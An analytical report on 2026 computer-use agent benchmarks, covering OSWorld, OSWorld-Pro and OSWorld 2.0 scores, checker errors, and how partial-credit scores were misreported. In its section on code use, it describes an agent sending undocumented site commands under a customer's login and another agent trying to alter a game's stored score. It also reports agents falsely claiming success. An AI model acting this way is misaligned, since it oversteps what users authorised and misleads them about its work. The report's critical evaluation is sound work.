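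The human score also comes from the unrepaired test. If ten of the students' 102 failures were due to faults that have since been corrected, the human score on the new version would be 2.7 points higher, enough to cancel GPT-5.4's lead. Many of the 300 faults couldn't have affected the students, because they arose when websites changed after the students had finished. But a checker that rejected a correct spreadsheet in 2025 would probably have rejected it in 2024 too. XLANG Lab kept using the old human score when it released the repaired test.

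The evidence from March 2026 therefore suggests that GPT-5.4 did about as well as technically able beginners on short tasks, but it does not show that the model did better.

### The scores in the summer of 2026

Later models left less room for doubt. These are the six highest-scoring systems in the official results at the start of August 2026, leaving out a second version of Pointer and an agent called Coasty:

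| System | Date | Score | Separate tool for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 25 | 90.2% | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | August 1 | 86.0% | no |
| Pointer, with Claude Opus 4.7 | May 21 | 83.6% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | August 1 | 83.4% | no |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July 9 | 80.7% | no |
| Holo3 (H Company) | April 20 | 80.4% | no |

All were limited to 100 steps. Holo3's score is the average of two runs, and the other scores come from one run each. The official list has no entry for Claude Opus 4.6 or for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released before Opus 5.

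Claude Fable 5 scored 13.6 points above the students' 72.36%, a lead of about 50 tasks and more than four times the standard error of the difference. The students would have matched it on the repaired test only if faults in the original test had caused about half of their 102 failures. That is possible but unlikely, so by August 2026 the best general models were very probably better at OSWorld's tasks than the students had been. By then, models from Anthropic, Meta, H Company, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had all officially passed the students' score without a separate tool for running code.

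The 90.2% belongs to what Xie and colleagues call an agentic framework, a system that organizes one or more models into a fixed workflow. In a common arrangement, one model plans the steps and another finds where to click. Such a framework can add a lot to a model's score. Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% inside Pointer, which also let it run code. Results with Claude Opus 4.5 ranged more widely still:

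| Harness for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent S, one attempt | 66.0% |
| Anthropic's own test | 66.3% |
| UiPath Screen Agent | 67.1% |
| HIPPO | 74.5% |
| VLAA-GUI | 76.3% |

UiPath, which sells robotic process automation (RPA) software for scripting office tasks, had by then built its own agent. Opus 4.5 scored either six points below the human score or four points above it, depending on the harness.

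The top scores had also become hard to interpret. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent led Fable 5 by about 15 tasks, which could still be chance. It failed only about 36 tasks, roughly the number that Epoch AI had judged to contain serious errors. These may not be the same tasks, since some errors make a task too easy and XLANG Lab had continued to fix others. But with so few failures left, an agent can raise its score as much by learning what a faulty checker accepts as by getting better at using a computer.

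### Failures that were really successes

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and their co-authors tested how reliable the checkers were in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They took 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from WebArena and three other tests of web tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately reviewed the screenshots and actions from every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 attempts, including all those on which the two models disagreed.

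The reviewers concluded that 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3%, were wrong verdicts. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, a fault in the test made the task impossible. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%.

For OSWorld-Verified the figure was ten out of 57, or 17.5%. Eight were correct solutions that the checker wasn't written to accept. One of the other two was a task to display the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery. All 57 attempts came from the repaired version, so two months of work on more than 300 faults had left a noticeable number unfixed.

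These percentages apply to recorded failures, not to all attempts. If 17.5% of GPT-5.4's failures were wrong verdicts, its true score would be about four points higher than the reported 75.0%. For Fable 5, which failed 14% of tasks, the correction would be about 2.5 points. The rate may be higher than 17.5% for strong agents, because they make fewer mistakes of their own but are still marked as failing broken tasks. A correction would also raise the human score, since similar checkers had marked people's work.

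The audit covered only failures, however, so it does not show that published scores are too low. Some recorded successes must also be wrong because some checkers are too lenient, but the audit gives no estimate of how many.

The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with one another. On the 104 attempts that both people and models judged, the share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Judging whether an agent has fulfilled a vaguely worded request is difficult even with every screenshot available.

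The 122 genuine failures show that agents' weaknesses had changed since 2024, when most of GPT-4V's failed attempts on OSWorld included inaccurate clicks. In the audit, picking the wrong place or control was the decisive error in only nine cases. The most common fault, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked a button labeled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

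### OSWorld-Pro: following the work step by step

A checker that inspects only the finished result doesn't show how far an agent got before it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, follows each attempt from beginning to end. It has 305 new tasks, written with the help of language models, and each is divided into subgoals, about nine on average, that an agent has to complete in order. For example, if the task is to edit a picture and put it in a report, the agent has to edit the picture before inserting it.

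The tasks also use 31 programs, compared with 13 in OSWorld, and the average task involves between three and four of them. One group of 79 tasks runs on less common versions of Linux, with different menus and window layouts.

Twenty-five annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours labeling the purpose of each step in the recorded attempts and whether it helped. Wang and colleagues used these labels to choose an automatic judge. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the final human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, but for the scores, the human annotators decided which subgoals were feasible.

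Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that their test is harder, and it probably is. But the two figures come from different tasks and different kinds of judge, so the gap doesn't mean that Opus 5 cheated or got lucky on 8% of OSWorld.

The older Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 77.7%. With 305 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the differences among the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 74.8%, are too small to rank them reliably. Sol was also the judge, which might have biased the scores in its favor, but four Claude models still ranked above it.

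Sol completed 93.1% of individual subgoals and Opus 5 only 85.6%, although Opus 5 finished slightly more tasks. By a rough calculation, Sol missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Opus 5 missed more than half. A person who had to finish the job by hand might therefore prefer Sol, but someone who needed the whole job done would have little reason to prefer either model.

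The step-by-step records also show waste that a final score does not. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps unrelated to the goal. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 40 steps on each impossible subgoal it attempted, four times as many as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model related to Sol, completed 74.4% of the tasks for about 51 cents each, while Sol cost $9.56 per task for almost the same result.

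Some models with good OSWorld scores did far worse on the new tasks. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had an official score of 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, about the same as OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. On OSWorld-Pro it completed 28.9% of the tasks, and on the unfamiliar versions of Linux only 10.1%. There it often missed basic targets such as the button that closes a window. Wang and colleagues suggest that models get little practice on unusual desktops because few customers use them. They did not test GPT-5.4, which might have done much better.

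## June 2026: OSWorld 2.0 tests work that takes people hours

The typical OSWorld task took a student about two minutes, and by mid-2026 the best agents were completing more than 80% of the benchmark's tasks. In June 2026, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested in June completed about a fifth of them. Newer models have done much better, but the June tests still provide the most detailed account of how agents fail at long jobs.

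In a talk written up in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), project co-lead Mengqi Yuan said the new benchmark was built because the old one was "nearly saturated", although everyone knew that agents were still unreliable at real work.

### The 108 tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks. They learned a program from tutorials and documentation, thought of a realistic piece of work, and made the files and checker for it. The team also had a language model suggest tasks, but it tended to string together unrelated operations.

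The tasks range from filling in a visa application to rebuilding a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a design program, from an engineering drawing. About two-thirds of them need at least two programs or websites.

Browser tasks can use 31 websites that the team runs, most of them imitations of real services. MailHub replaces Gmail, TeamChat replaces Slack, and VaultBank replaces an online bank. The invented names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail by mistake. Each task comes with a consistent history, so the dates and amounts in the emails match those in the bank records.

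In ten tasks, the test software sends the agent new emails or chat messages while it works. The agent can also ask the user questions, which the original OSWorld told agents not to do. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from facts that the task's author supplied. Six tasks require the agent to realize that it needs to ask, and another six have something on the screen that keeps moving. These features affect at most 22 of the 108 tasks, so they can't explain most of the failures.

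The human times are approximate. Two annotators timed each task and recorded a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or two to five hours, and the team combined the midpoints. Two people also completed every task to check that it was possible. But Yuan and colleagues give no human success rate to compare with the original benchmark's 72.36%.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In one task, a user who attended an AI conference and gave a talk at Stanford University wants to be reimbursed for registration, flights and hotels. According to the instruction, the receipts are in the user's email, the charges can be confirmed in the bank account, and an earlier expense report has the user's personal details. The instruction does not include any amounts, account codes or employee number.

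One agent's attempt took 493 steps in five programs. These were the main ones:

| Step | Program | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Word processor | Read the employer's policy, which gives an account code for each kind of expense |
| 10 | MailHub | Looked through emails from the conference, the airline, Stanford and Airbnb |
| 97 | MailHub | Opened a receipt for three nights in San Diego, $1,230.62 |
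| 102 | MailHub | Opened a receipt for four nights in Menlo Park, $2,353.99 |
| 139 | ExpenseFlow | Found the employee number and cost center in an old report |
| 249 | VaultBank | Matched the flights and stays with the bank's records |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a script that put pictures of the evidence into three documents |
| 290 | ExpenseFlow | Began filling in the new report |
| 492 | ExpenseFlow | Submitted five expenses with the three documents attached |

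An office script could have done the final typing, but only if someone had first prepared a spreadsheet of amounts and codes. The agent spent more than half its steps gathering that information. The Menlo Park receipt, for example, lists $1,846.00 for the room, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in taxes before the total. An agent that copied the room price would claim too little. A new email can also change the claim partway through, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

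The agent got most of this right and scored 76%. It made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments, so an expenses department would probably have sent the claim back.

### How checkpoints become two scores

A task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. For checkpoint i, let wᵢ be its weight and cᵢ be 1 if the agent met it and 0 if not. The score for the task is

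partial score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The task counts toward binary completion only if every cᵢ is 1. Yuan said the weights reflect each part's importance and difficulty, so entering a name correctly earns less than getting the decisive figure right. Code scores most checkpoints. A language model scores the rest, such as whether an edited picture looks right, and these make up 11.5% of the total score.

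Suppose a task has 27 checkpoints of equal weight and an agent meets 26. Its partial score is 26/27, or 96%, but it has not completed the task. If the missed checkpoint is the amount of an airfare, the user gets a nearly correct expense claim without knowing which number is wrong.

Small error rates add up quickly under the binary rule. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint, and the checkpoints were independent, its chance of completing the task would be

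0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

An agent with 95% reliability on each checkpoint would have an average partial score of 95% but finish only a quarter of its tasks. It would need 97.5% reliability on each checkpoint to finish half of them, and 99.6% to finish 90%.

One mistake can cause an agent to fail several checkpoints, so real checkpoints are not independent. An agent that never opens the old expense report will get both the employee number and the cost center wrong. The checker doesn't require the agent to work in a particular order, but some results depend on earlier ones. Yuan gave the example of a calculation, which needs the right numbers first. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so an agent may meet every checkpoint on a web form and hardly any on a 3D model.

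As a result, failures cluster in certain tasks, and an agent finishes more of the other tasks than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 had an average partial score of 54.8% in June. With 27 independent checkpoints at that rate, it would have completed about one task in 11 million, but it completed about one in five.

The binary rule also magnifies the effect of faults in the checker. If the checker wrongly rejected one correct checkpoint in 200, about 13% of perfect attempts at a 27-checkpoint task would fail. Yuan and colleagues had coding agents and people look for such faults before the release, but some remained. In one visa task, Claude Opus 4.7 did the work properly but lost credit because of how the checker compared answers.

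Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the pass-or-fail score and leaves the partial score in the underlying data, which suits readers deciding whether to delegate a job.

### The June results

Yuan and colleagues gave every agent screenshots and a budget of 500 steps. Each step was one turn, in which some agents could take several actions. The researchers ran the models at their highest reasoning level, except for Qwen 3.7-Plus, which ran with extended reasoning off.

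| Model | Actions per turn | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.10 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.80 | 318 |
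| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | 327 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 | 179 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 | 174 |

Yuan and colleagues give Opus 4.8's score on OSWorld-Verified as 83.5%, four times its completion rate here.

Opus 4.8 cost $72 for a task that takes a person about 1.6 hours, which would have been roughly $45 per hour of human work replaced if it had finished every task. It finished only a fifth of them, so each completed task cost about $350, compared with about $196 for GPT-5.5. Someone would also have to check every result to find out which tasks were complete.

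Opus 4.8 completed about eight more tasks than GPT-5.5. With only 108 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so chance could produce a gap of this size. The difference in token use is clearer, with GPT-5.5 writing about 37,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.8 about 224,000.

A larger step budget would probably not have helped GPT-5.5. It scored about the same with 150, 300 and 500 steps, and the team judged that running out of steps or time seriously limited only one of its 108 attempts. The same problem affected 26 attempts by Opus 4.7.

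Yuan and colleagues call strict completion the hard "last mile", which understates the remaining work. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks and scored zero on about 20. Its average score on the rest works out to a little over 50%, far below the 96% in the example where the agent missed one checkpoint.

Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. Yuan and colleagues published this breakdown for four models, which do not include Opus 4.8:

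| Time a person needs | Tasks | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the four models completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But there are only 17 such tasks, and a model with a true completion rate of 16% would still fail all of them about one time in 20. The decline with task length is convincing mainly because it appears in all four models and begins before the longest group of tasks.

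Length is only part of the difficulty, since the best result on tasks under 45 minutes was 24%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had found that agents' success on software tasks depended mainly on how long the work took people. Yuan and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents, with an average partial score below 30%. Many of these required reacting quickly or checking a picture or video.

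### Why the agents failed

In a task about purchase orders, the agent has to fill in a spreadsheet using rules that a manager posts in TeamChat about what each team may buy. While the agent is reading other messages, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later, the manager raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Notifications for these messages appear in the corner of the screen. The spreadsheet will follow outdated rules if the agent doesn't read the messages or doesn't correct the rows it has already filled in.

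Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for one colleague's request. GPT-5.5 overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

Agents also lost track of requirements in the original instructions, such as the file format or the name of the finished document. Yuan attributed many mistakes on easy checkpoints to memory. An agent might read a number near the beginning and enter it incorrectly 300 steps later.

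When information was missing, agents often guessed or carried on without it. In the visa task, the applicant needs $18,000 to cover the program's costs, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. The website warns that it will reject applicants who don't have enough money. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked the user for a new certificate. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway.

Many agents stopped without checking the part of their work that mattered most. In one task, a user who is afraid of spiders wants them blacked out in a video game recording. The agent confirmed that the new video had the right length and frame rate, but in one scene it had put the black box on the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left. It scored 69%.

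GPT-5.5 reviewed records of the attempts, including its own, and people checked its labels. The review found that about 80% of the attempts by both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ended too early or with a false claim of success. It also found a possible mismatch with the scoring system or a fault in the environment in about 40% of each model's attempts, so some lost points may not have been the agent's fault.

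The team also divided the agents' activity into categories and found that every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. The agents made many mistakes, so they probably spent little time on repairs because they hadn't noticed what was wrong. Yuan and colleagues expect that more checking and repair would bring large gains, but they did not test this.

Poor clicking was a less important cause, as in the shorter tasks that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited.

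Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest when they have to find hidden information, keep track of many items, resolve contradictions or adapt to new messages. The scores only partly support this. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks with new messages, a higher rate than on the full benchmark. Opus 4.7's lowest average partial score was on the six tasks with moving screens. The conclusion relies more on their reading of individual attempts, which can show whether an agent ever reached the difficult part of a task.

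### Does writing code count as using a computer?

One of the tasks with a moving screen is to select a suite at a Paris hotel on a booking site. An advertisement drifts around the page, and its Close button has moved by the time an agent has processed a screenshot and clicked. GPT-5.5 got around the advertisement by typing a small program into the browser's address bar. This let it read the site's source code, where it found the internal commands for opening a hotel and a checkout page. It sent those commands directly, using the customer's login, and got full marks.

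Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its budget to code, APIs and direct changes to files, and that these were its main method in 77 of 108 attempts (71%). Opus 4.7 devoted 37% of its effort to code and 37% to the graphical interface.

As on OSWorld-Verified, agents could run code without a separate tool by typing commands into a terminal or a browser. This narrows the contrast that *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) draws between its system for long tasks, which gives the agent a tool for running code, and official OSWorld 2.0 tests, which typically rely on the graphical interface.

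Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents turn to code because they can't operate an interface as well as a person. In one browser game task, for instance, Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score instead of playing. Steelman Labs has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing a competing system with a separate component for controlling the mouse. Its claim that agents bypassed most tasks also goes too far. Opus 4.7 relied mainly on code in only 15 of its 108 attempts, although it combined code with clicking in about half.

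Steelman Labs also expects proper use of the interface to be more efficient and reliable than these workarounds. The June results don't show this. GPT-5.5 relied on code the most, yet it matched Opus 4.7's partial score with a quarter of the output tokens. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that code was the more efficient method, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that code is wasteful.

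It often makes no difference to the user whether the agent writes a script or does each step by hand. In the expense task, the agent wrote a script to put its evidence into three documents, and a person who knew how might have done the same. This should count as computer use, just as using a spreadsheet formula does, even though the person hasn't done the addition by hand.

Code is a worse substitute for using a program when the user needs what the program itself would have produced. In one task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on animating objects on a slide, then produced a series of finished images, which the user could not edit as objects. In the purchase-order task, it changed the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote the protected row.

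The hotel booking is harder to defend. The customer asked for a suite and got it, but most people would not expect an assistant to search a company's source code and send the company undocumented commands in their name. The test site was a copy with simple internal commands, so this method may not work on a real booking site, which might also block the commands or treat them as an attack. Yuan and colleagues also found harmful side effects in some runs, even when the agent completed the task.

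OSWorld 2.0 is meant to test how well agents operate a graphical interface, but their use of code makes the scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with moving screens, but at least two of those successes are not evidence of good timing, because it bypassed the moving part. One was a game in which its program read the picture and pressed the keys. A second score, for attempts with no terminal and no access to a page's code, would show how well an agent handles the interface itself.

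### Scores since June

XLANG Lab revised the tasks in August 2026. According to Vellum, which reproduced Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5 completed 39.6% of the revised tasks, with a partial score of 75.4%, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7%, with a partial score of 77.9%. The changes to some of the tasks make the comparison with Opus 4.8's 20.6% inexact, but they are unlikely to explain all of a doubling in the completion rate in about two months.

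Scores have continued to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for the model of that name. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November, lists partial scores on a set of tasks labeled "offline" from a later version, OSWorld 2.1, with 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on this set, nearly six points more than on the August tasks, so part of the apparent improvement since the summer comes from the change of test. Anthropic's table does not give the share of tasks each model completed.

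## September to December 2026: how GPT-6 Astra's results were reported

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, calling it "the world's best computer use model" and reporting a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks. That score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the best agent's 20.6% in June, which counts only finished tasks. Several news reports left out this difference.

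### What OpenAI published

OpenAI compared Astra with its previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with some of Anthropic's models on three tests of computer use:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 48.7% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 76.9% | not given | 87.3% |

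Agents' Last Exam gives agents long, economically valuable professional tasks with verifiable results, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* results page. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can read a screen and find the exact spot to click, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu explains.

The largest gain was on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Astra missed 7.3% of targets and Sol missed 23.1%. But by June, poor clicking was no longer the main reason agents failed at long tasks. This may be why Astra gained only about six points on Agents' Last Exam and seven on OSWorld 2.0.

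OpenAI also reported that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and Sol roughly 75, a saving of about 47%.

The text of the announcement gives the 72.6% with little explanation, but in the results table OpenAI labels the row "v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score". This means that:

- OpenAI used the revised release of August 8.
- The agents attempted only the tasks that work without internet access.
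- The score gives partial credit, so it is not a completion rate.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks the offline set contains, how many steps it allowed or how many times it ran the test. It said each score is the highest a model reached at any reasoning setting. Astra has five settings, and picking the best of several results slightly favors lucky runs.

The times of 40 and 75 minutes are estimates from what OpenAI calls "latency simulations". OpenAI doesn't explain its method. A common method is to divide the number of tokens a model writes by its writing speed in tokens per second, which leaves out delays such as a slow web page. The comparison can still be fair if both models were simulated the same way, but a customer might wait for more or less than 40 minutes.

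Astra finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as Sol on what OpenAI calls the Mind2Web benchmark. OpenAI had also updated Codex, the harness around the model, so the harness may account for some of the speedup.

The table has no computer-use scores for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Anthropic had reported a partial score of 77.9% for it on OSWorld 2.0, five points above Astra's. OpenAI had reason to omit that score because Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. The Claude scores OpenAI did report for this benchmark came from the benchmark's creators, who used the official settings. Still, OpenAI called Astra the world's best without comparing it with Fable 5.1, the model most likely to beat it.

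OpenAI also ran an internal safety test, using computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehavior. Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. All the models ran in a generic harness without the extra protections in OpenAI's products. With an automatic reviewer on, Astra's rate fell to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%. Because of how the tasks were selected, 2.4% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do harm in everyday use. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it picked the tasks. If it chose tasks on which its older models had misbehaved, the comparison would exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol.

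### Why the 72.6% is not a completion rate

The June and September results differ in almost every respect:

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| Metric | binary completion | partial score |
| Release | June | August |
| Tasks | all 108 | offline tasks only |
| Step budget | 500 | not stated |
| Tester | the benchmark's authors | OpenAI |

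The metric matters most because a partial score of 72.6% could correspond to a completion rate anywhere from 0% to 72.6%. The rate would be 0% if Astra met 72.6% of the checkpoints in every task, and 72.6% if it met every checkpoint in 72.6% of the tasks and none in the rest. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give Astra's completion rate, Snorkel AI has no entry for Astra, and Steel.dev lists only the partial score.

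Other agents' results give a rough idea. The table combines figures from Snorkel AI, Steel.dev and Vellum:

| Agent | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's test) | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, second-highest reasoning setting (Snorkel AI's list) | 73.1% | 33.3% |
| Sai (Simular's test) | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic's test) | 72.9% | 36.1% |
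| GPT-5.6 Sol (Snorkel AI's test) | 62.7% | 27.3% |

The three agents closest to Astra's partial score completed between 28% and 36% of the tasks. Astra probably also completed about a third, which would be clear progress since June but far from three-quarters. This is an estimate, because Astra attempted a different set of tasks from the others.

On the day OpenAI announced Astra, Snorkel AI published *OSWorld 2.0*, its account of Mengqi Yuan's talk, under a headline that read in part that agents "Still Fail Four Out of Five Tasks". This was correct for the June results, but a reader who also saw OpenAI's 72.6% might have thought that one of the two figures had to be wrong.

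### Why June's partial score is not a strict match either

Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% in June is a better comparison for Astra's 72.6%. The metric is the same, but the release, the selection of tasks and the tester are different.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results give some idea of how much these differences matter. OpenAI originally reported a partial score of 62.6% for Sol, and Snorkel AI measured 62.7%. The Astra announcement lists Sol at 65.7%. The three extra points probably come from the tasks, grading or settings rather than from a better model.

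Three points is small compared with the 18-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Astra, so most of that gap is probably real progress. But it matters more for Astra's seven-point lead over Sol, which would look like ten points to someone who compared Astra's 72.6% with Sol's original 62.6%.

The published scores for Claude Opus 5 vary even more:

| Source | Tasks | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
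| Snorkel AI's own test | release not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| The benchmark's authors | August release, offline tasks | 70.2% | not given |
| Anthropic, average of five runs | release not stated | 70.6% | not given |
| Anthropic, later test | August release, with Anthropic's changes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Top entry on Snorkel AI's list | release not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |

The first and last rows are both for the highest reasoning setting with several actions per turn, but they differ by 9 points in partial score and 13 in binary completion. Snorkel AI doesn't explain the difference. One test may have used the June tasks and the other the August ones.

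In OpenAI's table, Astra led Opus 5 by 2.4 points. Either of the last two results for Opus 5 would have put it ahead of Astra. OpenAI had a fair reason to use the 70.2%, which came from the benchmark's authors and from the same release and offline tasks that OpenAI used for Astra. But the other two results show that a lead of two or three points between scores from different tests is weak evidence that one model is better.

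### How the press reported the scores

Huxiu called the 72.6% a completion rate and called the benchmark simply "OSWorld". On the original OSWorld, 72.6% would have put Astra level with the students who set the human score, and with Simular's Agent S, which had reported the same score nine months earlier. But the *cua-speedrun* study by Aggarwal and colleagues found that Astra scored about 91% on a sample of the original benchmark's tasks. Huxiu's wording therefore overstated what OpenAI had shown about Astra's ability to finish long tasks, and understated how well Astra did on short ones.

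Other reports were less misleading. TechRadar gave 72.6%, 65.7% and 70.2% as scores on OSWorld 2.0, without explaining what kind of score they were. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat, in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI had used an offline subset, but not that the score gave partial credit or that the times were simulated. Neither report called the 72.6% a completion rate, though many readers would assume it was one. OpenAI made the partial credit easy to miss by putting the words "partial score" only in the table.

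Five days before Astra's release, Cross (2026) had made a more serious version of the same mistake about Sai, an agent from Simular, in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*. Cross called Sai's 73% a "success rate" and concluded that the agent could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human help, leaving 27% for people.

Steel.dev lists the 73.0% as a partial score, with a binary completion rate of 28.25%. A company that gave Sai 100 of these tasks would therefore have about 72 incomplete ones, not 27. Sai cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed task, which is still far below the roughly $350 for Opus 4.8 in June. Mistaking the partial score for a completion rate would put Sai's cost per completed task at only about $22.

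Simular, which co-authored the benchmark, ran the test itself. Cross compared Sai's 73% with the companies' own partial scores of 70.6% for Opus 5 and 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 ranked first when measured by finished tasks, completing 31.4% in Snorkel AI's test, while Sol completed 27.3%, one point less than Sai. These gaps amount to at most three or four of the benchmark's 108 tasks, so the three agents were about equally likely to finish a task.

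### Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4

In November, Anthropic published a table of partial scores on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 89.3%, and Fable 5.1 has 83.5%. Among competitors' models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra has 79.5%.

Fable 5.1, the model missing from OpenAI's computer-use results, is four points ahead of Astra. The table comes from a competitor of OpenAI, and if the offline set has around 60 tasks, four points is only two or three tasks. Still, the result makes OpenAI's claim to have had the world's best computer-use model in September look doubtful. Astra's score in the table is seven points higher than in OpenAI's announcement, presumably because the tasks or the testing method changed.

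Google reported 69.2% for another of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, on the offline tasks of the August release. According to Steel.dev, this was the best of three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of three will average about 1.7 points higher than a typical run. That is half the gap between Argon's and Astra's scores, and it favors Argon.

Steel.dev calculated its 70.5% figure for GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI's statement that the model was 2.1 points below Astra. OpenAI did not publish the 70.5% figure itself.

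OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better computer use for the newer models. Neither Snorkel AI nor Steel.dev lists an OSWorld 2.0 score for them. On Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 4. OpenAI reported a higher score, 59.3%, for the older GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't mean that the newer model is worse, because Snorkel AI's figures are for version 1.1 of the test, and OpenAI didn't specify a version or say whether its figure was a pass rate.

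### How fast the agents are

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra could fill out forms and move through web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). *cua-speedrun* provides a check on this claim, because Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on identical virtual machines instead of simulating the delays. Their clock runs from when the agent receives the instruction until it finishes or reaches a limit, so setup and grading time are excluded. They also recorded the cost of each attempt.

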